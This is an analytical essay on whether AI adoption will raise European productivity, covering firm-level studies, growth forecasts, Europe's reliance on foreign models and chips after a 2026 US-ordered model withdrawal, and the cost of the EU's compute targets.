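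Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow had a smaller dip in productivity. Kutno is such a plant. A toolmaker that makes small batches for different customers has fewer repeated examples for a model to learn from, so it should expect a harder start.

### Studies that find little effect

In late 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be especially useful, including accountancy, software development and teaching. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out. Two years after its launch, they found no detectable effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users.

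However, chatbots had changed the work itself. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and trained people, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. About 35% of the new AI-related work consisted of checking what chatbots had produced or making sure that people used them properly. Such work can use up some of the time saved. For example, a teacher might save an hour on lesson plans but spend half of it looking for homework written by ChatGPT.

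Executives report small effects too. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives in their four-country survey how AI had changed their firms' sales per employee over the past three years. About 89% said it had made no difference, and the average gain was 0.29%. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, American finance executives' estimates of AI's effects on revenue and staff numbers implied a gain of about 0.6% in 2025. When asked directly about output per worker, the executives put the gain at around 2%. Baslandze and colleagues suggest the first figure is lower because revenue takes time to catch up and doesn't yet reflect better quality. People may also overestimate how much a new tool helps them.

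*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no consistent link between deeper AI adoption and revenue per employee at the largest American companies from 2016 to 2025. This is weak evidence, because revenue per employee differs widely between industries, such as oil and restaurants, for reasons unrelated to AI. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey got about as much financial value from AI as a year earlier, although more of them were using AI agents.

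### Why the results differ

| Study | What it measured | Years | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Turnover per employee | 2019–2024 | Data analytics and AI of any kind |
| McElheran and colleagues | Productivity of factories and manufacturing firms | 2012–2021 | Industrial AI, before chatbots |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Pay and hours | Up to 2024 | Chatbots |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives' estimates of AI's effect on sales per employee | About 2023–2025 | Any |
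| Baslandze and colleagues | Executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue and staff | 2025 | Any |

The Danish and European studies conflict mainly over wages. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure productivity, because their financial data on firms ended in 2022. A chatbot could make a Danish accounting firm more profitable without changing anyone's pay or hours. Their finding on employment agrees with the European one. But wages were about 3% higher in European firms that used AI, which is more than the Danish data allow for chatbots. If the European estimate partly reflects good management, that could explain the difference, since well-managed firms also tend to pay more.

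The executives' answers are less precise than they look. Yotzov and colleagues offered them five choices, including no effect, a gain of up to 5% and a gain of more than 5%. Price changes or a big order can easily move a firm's sales per employee by several per cent in a year, so a manager whose firm gained 1% from AI would hardly notice it and would probably tick "no effect". The true average may therefore be higher than 0.29%.

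The effect on productivity also depends on the kind of AI. A machine-vision system in 2021 needed the factory's own data, new equipment and a different way of working, so it could seriously reduce productivity before raising it. A chatbot subscription costs little and causes little disruption, but it also leaves most of the firm unchanged. Chatbots probably account for most of the recent growth in European adoption, so the small gains that executives report are unsurprising. None of these studies covers the AI agents that companies deployed in 2026, which can complete longer tasks by themselves and may raise or lower productivity by more.

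The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity more over the next three years, by an average of 1.4%. American executives expect 2.3% and German executives only 0.9%. Across the four countries, 37% of firms expect AI to make them more productive by about the end of 2028, less than half the share of manufacturers that Snabe hopes to see by 2030.

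## From firms to economic growth

If AI makes the average firm that adopts it 4% more productive, the whole economy gains much less than 4%, because many people work in firms that don't use AI or use it for little of their work. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect AI to add about 0.2 percentage points a year to European productivity growth. The blueprint quotes a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points, which is based on more optimistic assumptions and mainly describes the United States and Britain. Nearly all such forecasts multiply the same few quantities, and they differ because economists choose different values for them.

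### The standard calculation

The formula is:

Productivity gain ≈ share of work AI can do × share of that work where firms use it × share of cost saved

This is the same calculation as the toolmaker's. Its office staff accounted for 5% of the firm's working hours and saved 40% of them, which freed 2% of the total. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 why this also works for an economy: when a small part of it becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of costs. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize that year, applied this to AI, and most other forecasters have used his method.

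Suppose the tasks that AI can do make up 35% of Europe's labour costs. Over ten years firms come to use AI for 40% of that work, and where they use it they save 30% of the cost:

35% × 40% × 30% = 4.2%

That is about 0.4 percentage points a year. If firms use AI for only 20% of the work, the gain halves to 2.1%, or 0.2 points a year. Errors in the three inputs also multiply, so if each is a third too high, the estimate is more than twice what it should be.

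The 4.2% saving is a share of labour costs. Forecasters often report total factor productivity instead, which also counts capital. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the same saving raises total factor productivity by only about 2.4%. Once firms have bought the machines and buildings to match their higher output, output per worker rises by roughly the full 4.2%. This is why the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) gives two ranges for the United States from the same assumptions: 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity.

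### Where the three numbers come from

Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of work that AI can do. The most popular measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked people and GPT-4 to assess the tasks in an American database of occupations. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), they assessed whether AI could halve the time a task takes at the same quality. The measure is therefore based on judgements about American jobs and the language models of 2023. Acemoglu used the measure to calculate that AI could do about 20% of the work in the American economy, weighted by wages.

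The share of this work that firms will use AI for is mostly a guess. Acemoglu took his estimate of 23% from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who had studied how often it would pay to replace human eyesight at work with computer vision. He applied it to tasks that mostly involve language. Svanberg and colleagues also found that the share could reach about 80% if AI systems became much cheaper.

Economists have measured the cost saved much better, through experiments in which the gains range from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. But the experiments tend to cover tasks that suit AI, and saving time on one task speeds up the whole job by less. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for colleagues to review it.

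The evidence from firms provides a rough check on the inputs above. With those inputs, a firm that used AI for all the work AI can do would save 35% × 30%, or 10.5%, of its labour costs. The European Investment Bank study found a gain of about 4%, so either firms use AI for well under half of that work, or they save less than 30% when they do.

The formula also treats every use of AI as equally valuable. Firms probably start with the easiest tasks, in which case later uses will add less value. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of firms can't settle this, because most of them record only whether a firm uses AI or how much it invests.

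### A one-off gain

Economists can also start from firms instead of tasks. Suppose that firms employing a further 30% of Europe's workers adopt AI, and that each becomes 4% more productive:

30% × 4% = 1.2%

Output per worker ends up 1.2% higher than it would have been, and stays there. If adoption takes ten years, growth is about 0.12 percentage points a year faster during that time, then returns to its old rate. The EU needs productivity to grow by roughly 0.6% a year until 2050 just to make up for its shrinking workforce, so the 1.2% gain would cover two years of that growth.

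Even 1.2% may be too high, because most of the firms that have not yet adopted AI are small, and small firms showed no measurable gain. But the example leaves out firms that already use AI and learn to use it better. A chemical company that moves from using chatbots to controlling its reactors with AI does not raise the adoption rate, but it could gain far more than a hundred small firms that buy their first AI licence.

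### Where the blueprint's figure comes from

According to Mesazhi, the blueprint projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over the next decade in the G7 economies most exposed to AI. Mesazhi gives no source, but the range, period and description of the countries match those in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by four OECD economists (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025).

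They name the United States and the United Kingdom, neither of which is in the EU, as examples of these highly exposed economies. Their range for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points. The forecasts cover only the G7, which includes three of the EU's 27 members (France, Germany and Italy). Some of the other 24 use far less AI.

The OECD economists assume that AI saves 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results they found. They count a firm as a user only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, which is stricter than Eurostat's definition. To project adoption, they borrow the S-shaped curves along which earlier technologies spread, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again:

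| Scenario | AI spreads like | What AI can do | Gain in labour productivity growth across the G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models of 2023 | 0.2–0.4 points a year |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | The same models with extra software | 0.5–1.0 |
| Fast | Mobile phones | The same models with extra software | 0.8–1.3 |

Europe would therefore come near the top of the blueprint's range only if AI spread through firms' core business as fast as mobile phones spread. That would resemble the American computer boom of the mid-1990s, when information technology added an estimated 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

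The economists expect 30% to 60% of firms in Germany and the United States to use AI intensively by 2034, but only 15% to 50% of firms in France and Italy. The mix of industries also matters, because AI can help with 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, professional services, telecoms, media and information technology, compared with 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The first group of industries makes up about a quarter of the American economy but only about 15% of Germany's or Italy's.

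This makes it odd to quote the figure in a plan for industrial AI. Filippucci and colleagues expect countries that rely on manufacturing to gain less, because AI still has limited uses there. Their measure of exposure covers language models, so it would include the toolmaker's quotations and emails but not the camera that finds scratched parts. The 0.4 to 1.3 points come mostly from banks, consultancies and software companies. Industrial AI could bring Europe further gains, but the OECD range is not evidence of how large they would be.

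### Low and high estimates

Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest of the well-known ones. He assumes that AI can do 20% of the economy's work and that using it is profitable for 23% of that, so AI takes over less than 5% of the work. He also assumes that AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%, or their total costs by about 15%, which raises total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, lowers this to about 0.55%. With the extra investment that follows, he expects total output to be 1% to 1.5% higher after a decade.

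Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, applied Acemoglu's method to 31 European countries for the IMF. They estimated a gain of 1.1%, higher than Acemoglu's mainly because they thought AI could do more of the work. They expected European firms to use AI less than American ones, for 18% of the tasks it can do, because European wages are lower, so replacing an hour of work saves less money. They also assumed the gain would arrive in five years rather than Acemoglu's ten, which by itself doubles their yearly figure.

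Their estimates vary widely between countries. Luxembourg gains 2%, more than four times as much as Romania, because it has higher wages and a large financial sector. With AI, poorer members might therefore catch up more slowly. For Norway, the estimates ranged from almost nothing to 5.1% across the 44 combinations of assumptions the economists tried.

They also estimated the effect of regulation, which Snabe wants to simplify. Data privacy laws, the AI Act and national rules on who may practise a profession would together cut the gain by over 30%. The economists assumed that these rules halve what AI can do in the work they affect, a midpoint between no effect and a complete block. The result therefore illustrates how much strict rules could reduce the gain, but isn't evidence that they reduce it this much. Even a cut of this size would lower annual growth by less than 0.1 percentage points.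 More than a third of the cut comes from the national rules on professions, which most debates about AI regulation overlook.

Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel prize in 2025, and Simon Bunel are more optimistic than Acemoglu. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, they use his formula and change only the inputs. Their median estimate for the United States is 0.68 points a year, about ten times his. For their highest estimate, 1.24 points, they assume that AI can do about 68% of the work, that firms use it for 80% of that, and that it saves 40% of the labour cost.

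| Forecast | Economy | Measure | Gain in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | Total factor productivity | Under 0.1 |
| Misch and colleagues | 31 European countries | Total factor productivity | 0.2 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Italy and Japan | Labour productivity | 0.2–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States and United Kingdom | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
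| Aghion and Bunel | United States | Total factor productivity | 0.07–1.24 |

The measured effects on firms fit the lower half of this table better than the upper half only in that they come from older AI, used by firms that had barely begun to reorganise. For AI as it was up to 2024, the most defensible figure for Europe is close to the IMF's 0.2 points.

### Stronger models and agents

Acemoglu has kept his forecast. In a 2026 essay reported by Inc. Russia, he conceded that models had improved faster than he and other experts expected, but said he saw few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things. He compares AI with electricity, which only half of factories and homes used in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. He also describes dictating with software that promises 99% accuracy and having to reread every letter because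 the wrong 1% can change the meaning of a sentence. He calls his figure of 5% of work "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *'AI won’t take your job anytime soon'*.

Acemoglu told Fortune in June that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and that he doubted it was near. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, quotes him as saying that this makes such AI "really relevant for these productivity projections". The same argument implies that gains could be larger if such AI arrives sooner than he expects. His 20% figure describes what 2023 models could do with simple office tasks, and it looks less and less like an upper limit as AI agents take on longer and harder work. His point about slow adoption has held up better.

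The OECD economists raised their estimate of AI's contribution to annual total factor productivity growth from 0.25–0.6 percentage points in 2024 to 0.3–0.9 in a later version of *Miracle or Myth?*. Moll and Imas (2026) are much more optimistic in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and they consider economic growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think growth above 10%, which some people at AI companies predict, is extremely unlikely in that time, because economies take a long and unpredictable time to absorb new technology.

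American growth has averaged a little over 2% in recent decades, so 4–5% would require AI to add two points or more. If AI could do 70% of all work, firms used it for 70% of that, and it saved 45% of the cost, the formula gives a gain of 22% over ten years, or about two points a year. Models may well become capable enough, but firms would also have to use AI for almost half of all the work in the economy, which for Europe means factories, building sites and care homes as well as offices. If AI becomes that capable, Snabe's emphasis on use becomes more important, because a country that adopts slowly would lose two points of growth a year instead of a fraction of one.

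### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts cheaper ways of doing today's work but leaves out new products, new industries and faster research. Acemoglu himself thinks AI would do most good by letting people do things they couldn't do before. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, report an estimate that new commercial knowledge created with AI could add one percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth. They expect substantial but smaller gains in Europe. An extra percentage point a year for twenty years would make an economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise be, far more than the 1.1% they expect from adoption alone.

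Research has slow steps, however. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AI could design it in an afternoon, testing would still take eight years, so the process would be only a fifth shorter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) discusses several models of this problem. In one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, the tasks that improve slowly hold back growth even when AI can automate both production and research. In another, growth can still accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough. Which model fits better depends on how soon AI can take over the slow steps, such as running physical experiments.

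In the 1960s William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need fewer and fewer workers per car. Over time, activities like the quartet take up a larger share of spending and slow average productivity growth. AI could have the same effect in Europe. Suppose business services make up 20% of the economy and AI halves their cost. If customers then buy twice as much, the share stays at 20%. If they buy the same amount, it drops to about 11%, and each further improvement in these services matters about half as much. Care and building work, where AI helps less, then make up more of the economy.

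Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, found that this drag is small if customers switch readily to whatever becomes cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between sectors. European workers often can't move freely. A bank clerk in Frankfurt who wants to become a nurse in Munich needs years of training, a recognised qualification and somewhere to live.

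An economy can become more productive when workers move to more productive firms, even if no firm improves. Suppose half of all workers are in firms that produce €60,000 per worker and half are in firms that produce €100,000. The average is €80,000. If a tenth of all workers move from the weaker firms to the stronger ones and become as productive as their new colleagues, the average rises to €84,000. This 5% gain is larger than the 4.2% in the first example. AI could lead to such moves by helping the best firms grow, but only if those firms can hire and the weaker ones shrink.

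The formula assumes there is enough demand for the economy to use the hours AI saves. If the Kutno factory makes the same crisps in fewer hours, total output rises only if the workers make something else. Statistics can also miss real benefits. Statisticians measure much of a hospital's output by the treatments it provides, so if AI finds a tumour early enough to avoid a long course of chemotherapy, the hospital's measured output may fall.

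### Whether AI speeds up the spread of ideas

In the slides that 24 Chasa described, the Commission's AI expert claimed that AI also brings a more lasting gain by speeding up how an economy tries out, selects, expands and spreads new ideas.

AI makes some experiments cheaper, as the digital twin at Kutno does for new recipes. A small company can also have an AI agent build an app prototype. But most of the cost of changing a factory comes after the experiment, and money is still a problem because European companies depend heavily on bank loans. Meyers (2025) explains in *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI* that banks want to know they will be repaid, and they can't easily seize and sell an idea or software.

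Selection happens when firms with better ideas take customers and staff from other firms. Meyers argues that labour and company law hinders this in many parts of Europe. A company starts fewer projects if closing a failed one would be very expensive, and a weak competitor that survives for years keeps workers whom a better firm could use. Some European countries make it easier for firms to fail and support the people who lose their jobs. Denmark, the best-known example, has one of the EU's highest AI adoption rates, although it is also rich and highly digitalised.

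Bart van Ark sees expanding good ideas as Europe's greatest difficulty. He told the European Central Bank's annual forum in June 2026 that Europe doesn't lack inventions but struggles to turn them into large businesses, according to BTA's *Artificial Intelligence Will Test Europe's Ability to Boost Productivity* (2026). He blamed fragmented capital markets, too little finance for growing companies, and poor coordination between countries on technical standards and public purchasing, none of which AI removes.

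Van Ark also warned against favouring either invention or the spread of technology at the expense of the other. He thinks Europe can no longer catch up by adopting technologies developed elsewhere. This directly challenges Snabe's order of priorities, and it comes from one of the economists who did most to show that America's earlier lead came from using computers.

Meyers cites research showing that European companies have tended to adopt new technology 10 to 15 years after American ones. From 1995 to 2005, when American service firms were learning to use software, productivity in services grew by 3.2% a year in the United States and 0.9% in Europe. AI has been an exception so far, since about the same share of firms use it in both places, but it is harder for a firm to learn to use a chatbot as well as the best firm in its industry than to buy the same one.

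The expert's claim is therefore most convincing for experiments, but Europe is weaker at financing and expanding the promising ideas that result. If AI produces many more such ideas, Europe will lose more from this weakness. That strengthens the case for the reforms Draghi wanted, but it gives no reason to expect faster growth without them.

### What the statistics show so far

In the United States, productivity growth picked up before most firms had started using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve study mostly completed in June, concludes that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026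 than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, during which the share of firms using AI rose quickly.

AI has nevertheless raised American economic growth in another way, through companies' huge spending on data centres. This spending counts towards output whether or not anyone becomes more productive using the models. Europe has had little of it. Quinn's *Is Europe Already Too Far Behind in the AI Race?* reports an Oxford Economics forecast that data-centre investment in the EU will reach about €20 billion a year, or around 0.1% of the economy, even if capacity doubles by 2030. A comparison of American and European growth in 2025 and 2026 is therefore a better guide to who is building data centres than to who is using AI well.

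In the EU, output grew by about 1.5% in 2025 and employment by roughly 0.5%, so output per worker rose by around 1%, after falling in 2023 and hardly rising in 2024. AI is unlikely to explain most of this recovery. When energy prices jumped and sales fell, many European firms kept their staff, which lowered output per worker until sales recovered. Growth in output per worker can swing by a point or more from one year to the next, so a contribution of 0.2 points from AI would take many years to show up in the statistics. A contribution of two points would show up much sooner, but there is no sign of one yet in the American or European figures.

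## Dependence on foreign models, chips and compute

A region that uses AI without developing it has to pay others for it, and they can stop supplying it. This dependence matters more if Snabe's advice works, because a hospital that has reorganised its wards around an AI system can't easily go back. Both seminars already included the condition that Europe should keep a share of the value. By 30 November this had become a large part of the plan, and four of the blueprint's ten initiatives concern European models, control software, compute and chips. When von der Leyen received the blueprint, she put the danger more bluntly than Snabe, saying that if Europe has to rely on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy ...", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

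### Higher prices, lost access and weaker versions

A foreign supplier can raise its price, cut a customer off, or keep its best version for someone else. Each needs a different remedy.

Suppose a European hospital pays a foreign supplier €100,000 a year for software that saves it €400,000. A rival charges the same for similar software, but switching would cost a one-off €500,000 for new connections, testing and training. Spread over five years, that is €100,000 a year, so the supplier could double its price before the hospital would save money by switching. If there were no rival, the supplier could charge nearly €400,000, and almost the whole gain would leave Europe. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many data centres run on, some European cloud companies complained that their bills had risen about tenfold.

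AI models, by contrast, have become cheaper so far. Stanford's 2025 survey found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 had fallen more than 280-fold in about two years. The price risk therefore comes mainly from the cost of switching. If AI raised the EU's output by 1.2%, as in the earlier example, the gain would be worth about €220 billion a year. Foreign suppliers would take about €4 billion of it at Nordhaus's 2%, and about €43 billion at ten times that share.

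How quickly a cut-off hurts depends on where the model runs:

| What a European firm uses | What happens if the foreign supplier stops |
|---|---|
| A model on the supplier's own servers | The firm loses it at once |
| An open-weight model on an American company's cloud | The firm loses it until it can move the model to other machines |
| An open-weight model on European machines | The model keeps working, but the firm gets no newer version |
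| Chips already in a European data centre | The chips keep working, but the owner can't add more and may lose software updates |

Dependence on foreign chips would take the longest of these to cause problems, but it has already worried European governments. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It exempted ten EU members, including Germany and France, and capped the other 17 at roughly 50,000 chips each over three years, unless they or their suppliers got special permission. Poland, one of the 17, could not have filled one AI gigafactory without that permission. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

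Partial restrictions on access attract less attention because nothing visibly breaks. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that can interpret images. Its licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although they could use products that others had built with it. An EU toolmaker could not, for example, adapt Llama 4 for its inspection camera under that licence. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision in 2024, so Europe can reduce this risk partly by making its own rules clearer.

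### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, withdraw its two most advanced models. Europeans regained only one of them, although most accounts say that both came back on 1 July. According to Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Lagarde*, the general-use model returned after a few weeks, but the other, which has fewer safeguards against use in hacking, remained available only to organisations that the US government had vetted and approved.

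European users therefore experienced two of the three risks. They lost access to the general model for 19 days, and most still have no access to the other model. A bank in Milan now needs an American official's permission to use the strongest available model to look for security flaws in its own systems.

The episode did little damage. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said it passed without visible disruption to the financial system. But Anthropic had launched the general model, Claude Fable 5, only three days before the order, so hardly anyone could have built it into their work. The order also didn't cover Anthropic's older models, and customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. A similar order in 2030, against a model that thousands of hospitals had used for two years, would do much more damage.

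OpenAI also initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. Boursorama's *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques* (2026) quotes Lagarde as saying that control over access stopped being a hypothetical question in the summer.

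### Lagarde's warning

Lagarde gave her fullest warning in a speech in Vienna on 14 September, ten days after Snabe spoke to the commissioners (ECB, *A new age of capital*, 2026). She expects that within a few years AI will screen goods at borders, choose tax returns for audit, dispatch trains, monitor patients and clear bank payments. A foreign government that withdrew access or changed the terms would then affect every sector at once. She called this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe" and thought a partner could use it in talks on tariffs or digital taxes, according to Stan's *Lagarde* (2026).

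"Ever" is too strong. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports, and when it cut deliveries, the effects reached households, chemical plants and power stations within months. No European economy depends on American AI to that extent yet. But the comparison also supports her, because governments had known about the gas problem for years, Russian gas was cheap, and replacing it in a hurry was extremely expensive.

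Lagarde said Europe faces "an awkward choice", as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off*. It can hold back on AI because it can't protect its data, and so lose the growth AI would bring, or it can adopt AI quickly and become highly dependent. She estimates that quick adoption could make productivity up to 4% higher after a decade.

By her own figure, holding back seems the worse option unless cut-offs are long. Suppose Europe adopts AI, gains the 4%, and then loses access for 19 days every year. Even if each outage stopped a tenth of all economic activity, the yearly loss would be about 0.5% of output (10% × 19/365). A cut-off lasting a whole year would reduce output by 10%, which is more than two years of gains. Europe therefore needs a way to get through a long cut-off.

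Lagarde proposes models that are "good enough" for most tasks, rather than the best in the world, and that run in European data centres, so that the threat loses its force. On 1 October she told the annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, that Europe should also become an indispensable part of the AI supply chain, so that no one else controls its access to tools it needs. The ECB published the speech as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). Snabe's aim is close to hers. According to Mediafax, he told the Financial Times that Europe must be strong enough in the technology to have options and keep the value it creates. Key4biz describes the plan as building enough capacity to retain a choice, without pursuing every part of the supply chain.

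### The four technology initiatives

The initiative on models covers specialised models for industry and world models. A world model learns from video and sensor readings to predict what will happen next in a physical scene, such as which way a box will slide when a gripper pushes its corner. A robot can then rehearse a movement in the model before trying it in a warehouse, where mistakes are expensive. World models are a sensible choice for Europe, which is behind in AI, because nobody has a commanding lead in them and European factories have plenty of the video and sensor data needed to train them. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, left Meta in late 2025 to develop them at a new company in Paris, AMI Labs. The companies with the most compute may win here too, because learning from video takes far more computation than learning from text.

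The second initiative concerns governance, which in the blueprint means a layer of control software between a firm's applications and whichever AI model it uses. When the toolmaker's quotation software needs text, it sends a request to this layer. The layer checks what data the request may include, passes it to a model, and records the answer. If the model's supplier doubles the price or disappears, the firm switches the layer to another model without changing its own software.

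This is probably the cheapest protection in the plan, and it works against all three risks. In the hospital example, if switching cost €100,000 instead of €500,000, the supplier could raise its price by only €20,000 a year before the hospital left. But software can't make two models behave alike, so a firm has to keep test cases with known answers and run them on the new model before trusting it. For a certified medical product, the manufacturer may also need a new assessment. The layer doesn't help if every model behind it comes from companies that obey the same government.

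For compute, the aim is a 15% share of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, which gets a calculation of its own below.

The last initiative Snabe proposes is a European "design house" for AI chips used in machines and robots, according to HeadTopics' *EU-Blaupause*, a summary of an article by the German technology site heise. A camera that has to stop a milling machine within milliseconds can't wait for a response from a distant data centre, so it needs a small chip beside it that uses little power and withstands heat and vibration. This market suits Europe better than the market for giant model-training chips, which Nvidia dominates. A design house also doesn't need its own factory. Nvidia has none and relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make most of its advanced chips.

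For chip factories, the blueprint suggests either attracting a foreign contract manufacturer or founding a European company that licenses its production process from one of the industry's leaders. According to the blueprint, developing a completely European process below 2 nanometres, the most advanced generation, would be too slow and expensive. Both options have discouraging precedents. Germany offered Intel almost €10 billion for a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the plant in 2025. Japan is trying the licensing option with Rapidus, which uses technology from IBM. It has committed more than €10 billion of public money, although Rapidus has not yet shown that it can produce in volume at a profit.

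The EU's 2023 Chips Act set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the Commission now expects about 11.7%, according to *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026). Full independence isn't realistic for anyone. In March, Lagarde cited an estimate that building self-sufficient chip supply chains in every major region would cost over $1 trillion and raise prices by 35% to 65%, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*.

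### What a 15% share would take

Going from 5% to 15% sounds like a tripling, and would be one if the rest of the world stood still. It won't. If world capacity doubles every year for four years, it grows 16-fold. To triple its share, Europe's capacity has to grow three times as much:

16 × 3 = 48

This means multiplying capacity by about 2.6 every year until 2030. The result depends heavily on how fast others build:

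| World capacity each year | World growth over four years | Growth Europe needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by half | 5-fold | 15-fold |
| Doubles | 16-fold | 48-fold |
| Triples | 81-fold | 243-fold |

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had been doubling about every seven months, slightly faster than the rate in the bottom row, so doubling isn't an extreme assumption.

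The electricity needed grows more slowly than AI capacity because chips become more efficient. The blueprint estimates that by the end of 2026 two American data-centre sites with a combined 2.4 gigawatts (GW) will have more AI capacity than all of Europe, according to Adevărul. Europe's AI capacity is therefore below 2.4 GW. If it is 2 GW, 48 times as much would need 96 GW with today's chips. Epoch AI has found that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, they would be nearly four times as efficient after four years, so about 25 GW would be enough.

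HeadTopics gives the blueprint's target as 36 GW by 2030. This could mean AI alone or all data centres, but the figures fit the second reading well. All European data centres together now draw about 12 GW, according to the German article *Stromfresser sollen uns souverän machen*. If 10 GW of that serves ordinary websites, e-mail and company software, and that demand doesn't grow, a total of 36 GW would leave 26 GW for AI.

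On either reading, this is an enormous amount to build in four years. In June the Commission proposed to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and Snabe in effect wants the same tripling sooner. The Commission expects demand to reach 60 GW by 2035, but an EU official said current plans would deliver only 42 GW by then, according to taz's *Ressourcenhunger von KI*.

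#### Gigafactories

Von der Leyen pointed to the EU's 19 AI factories, which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and to the seven planned gigafactories. Soares cites an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that each gigafactory needs at least 100,000 advanced chips. Seven would need 700,000. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that comes to 1.4 GW, or 6% of the 24 GW that Europe would have to add. The gigafactories would contribute little to reaching 15%, but they could be very useful to European developers who can't get enough compute to train a large model.

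#### Power

If the additional 24 GW ran at full power all year, it would use about 210 terawatt-hours, roughly 8% of the EU's current electricity consumption. ECFR's *Why half-measures won't solve Europe's data-centre energy crisis* already forecasts a supply gap of 80 terawatt-hours by 2030, as data centres compete with heavy industry, heat pumps and electric cars. Data centres use 22% of Ireland's electricity and 4% of Germany's.

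Grid connections may limit new data centres more than power generation does. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's established hubs, such as Frankfurt and Amsterdam, wait seven to ten years on average for a connection. A company that applies there today would be connected after the deadline. Sites in Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have better prospects. ECFR would fast-track grid connections for heavy industry ahead of data centres. The plan is meant to help manufacturers, but its data centres would compete with them for grid connections, and manufacturers that can't get power won't benefit much from better AI models.

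#### Money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that one gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. At the lower figure, 24 GW costs about €1 trillion, or €250 billion a year:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of adding 24 GW by 2030 | About €1,000 billion |
| Commission's estimate for everything from energy to AI applications | €500 billion |
| Private investment in the June technology package | €200 billion |
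| Public money for the gigafactories | €10 billion |

The June figure comes from The National. Lagarde puts the shortfall in data-centre investment at up to €600 billion over ten years, which is lower partly because she measures what Europe would need to meet its own demand. Oxford Economics forecasts investment of €20 billion a year, even with capacity doubling, which is far below any of these figures.

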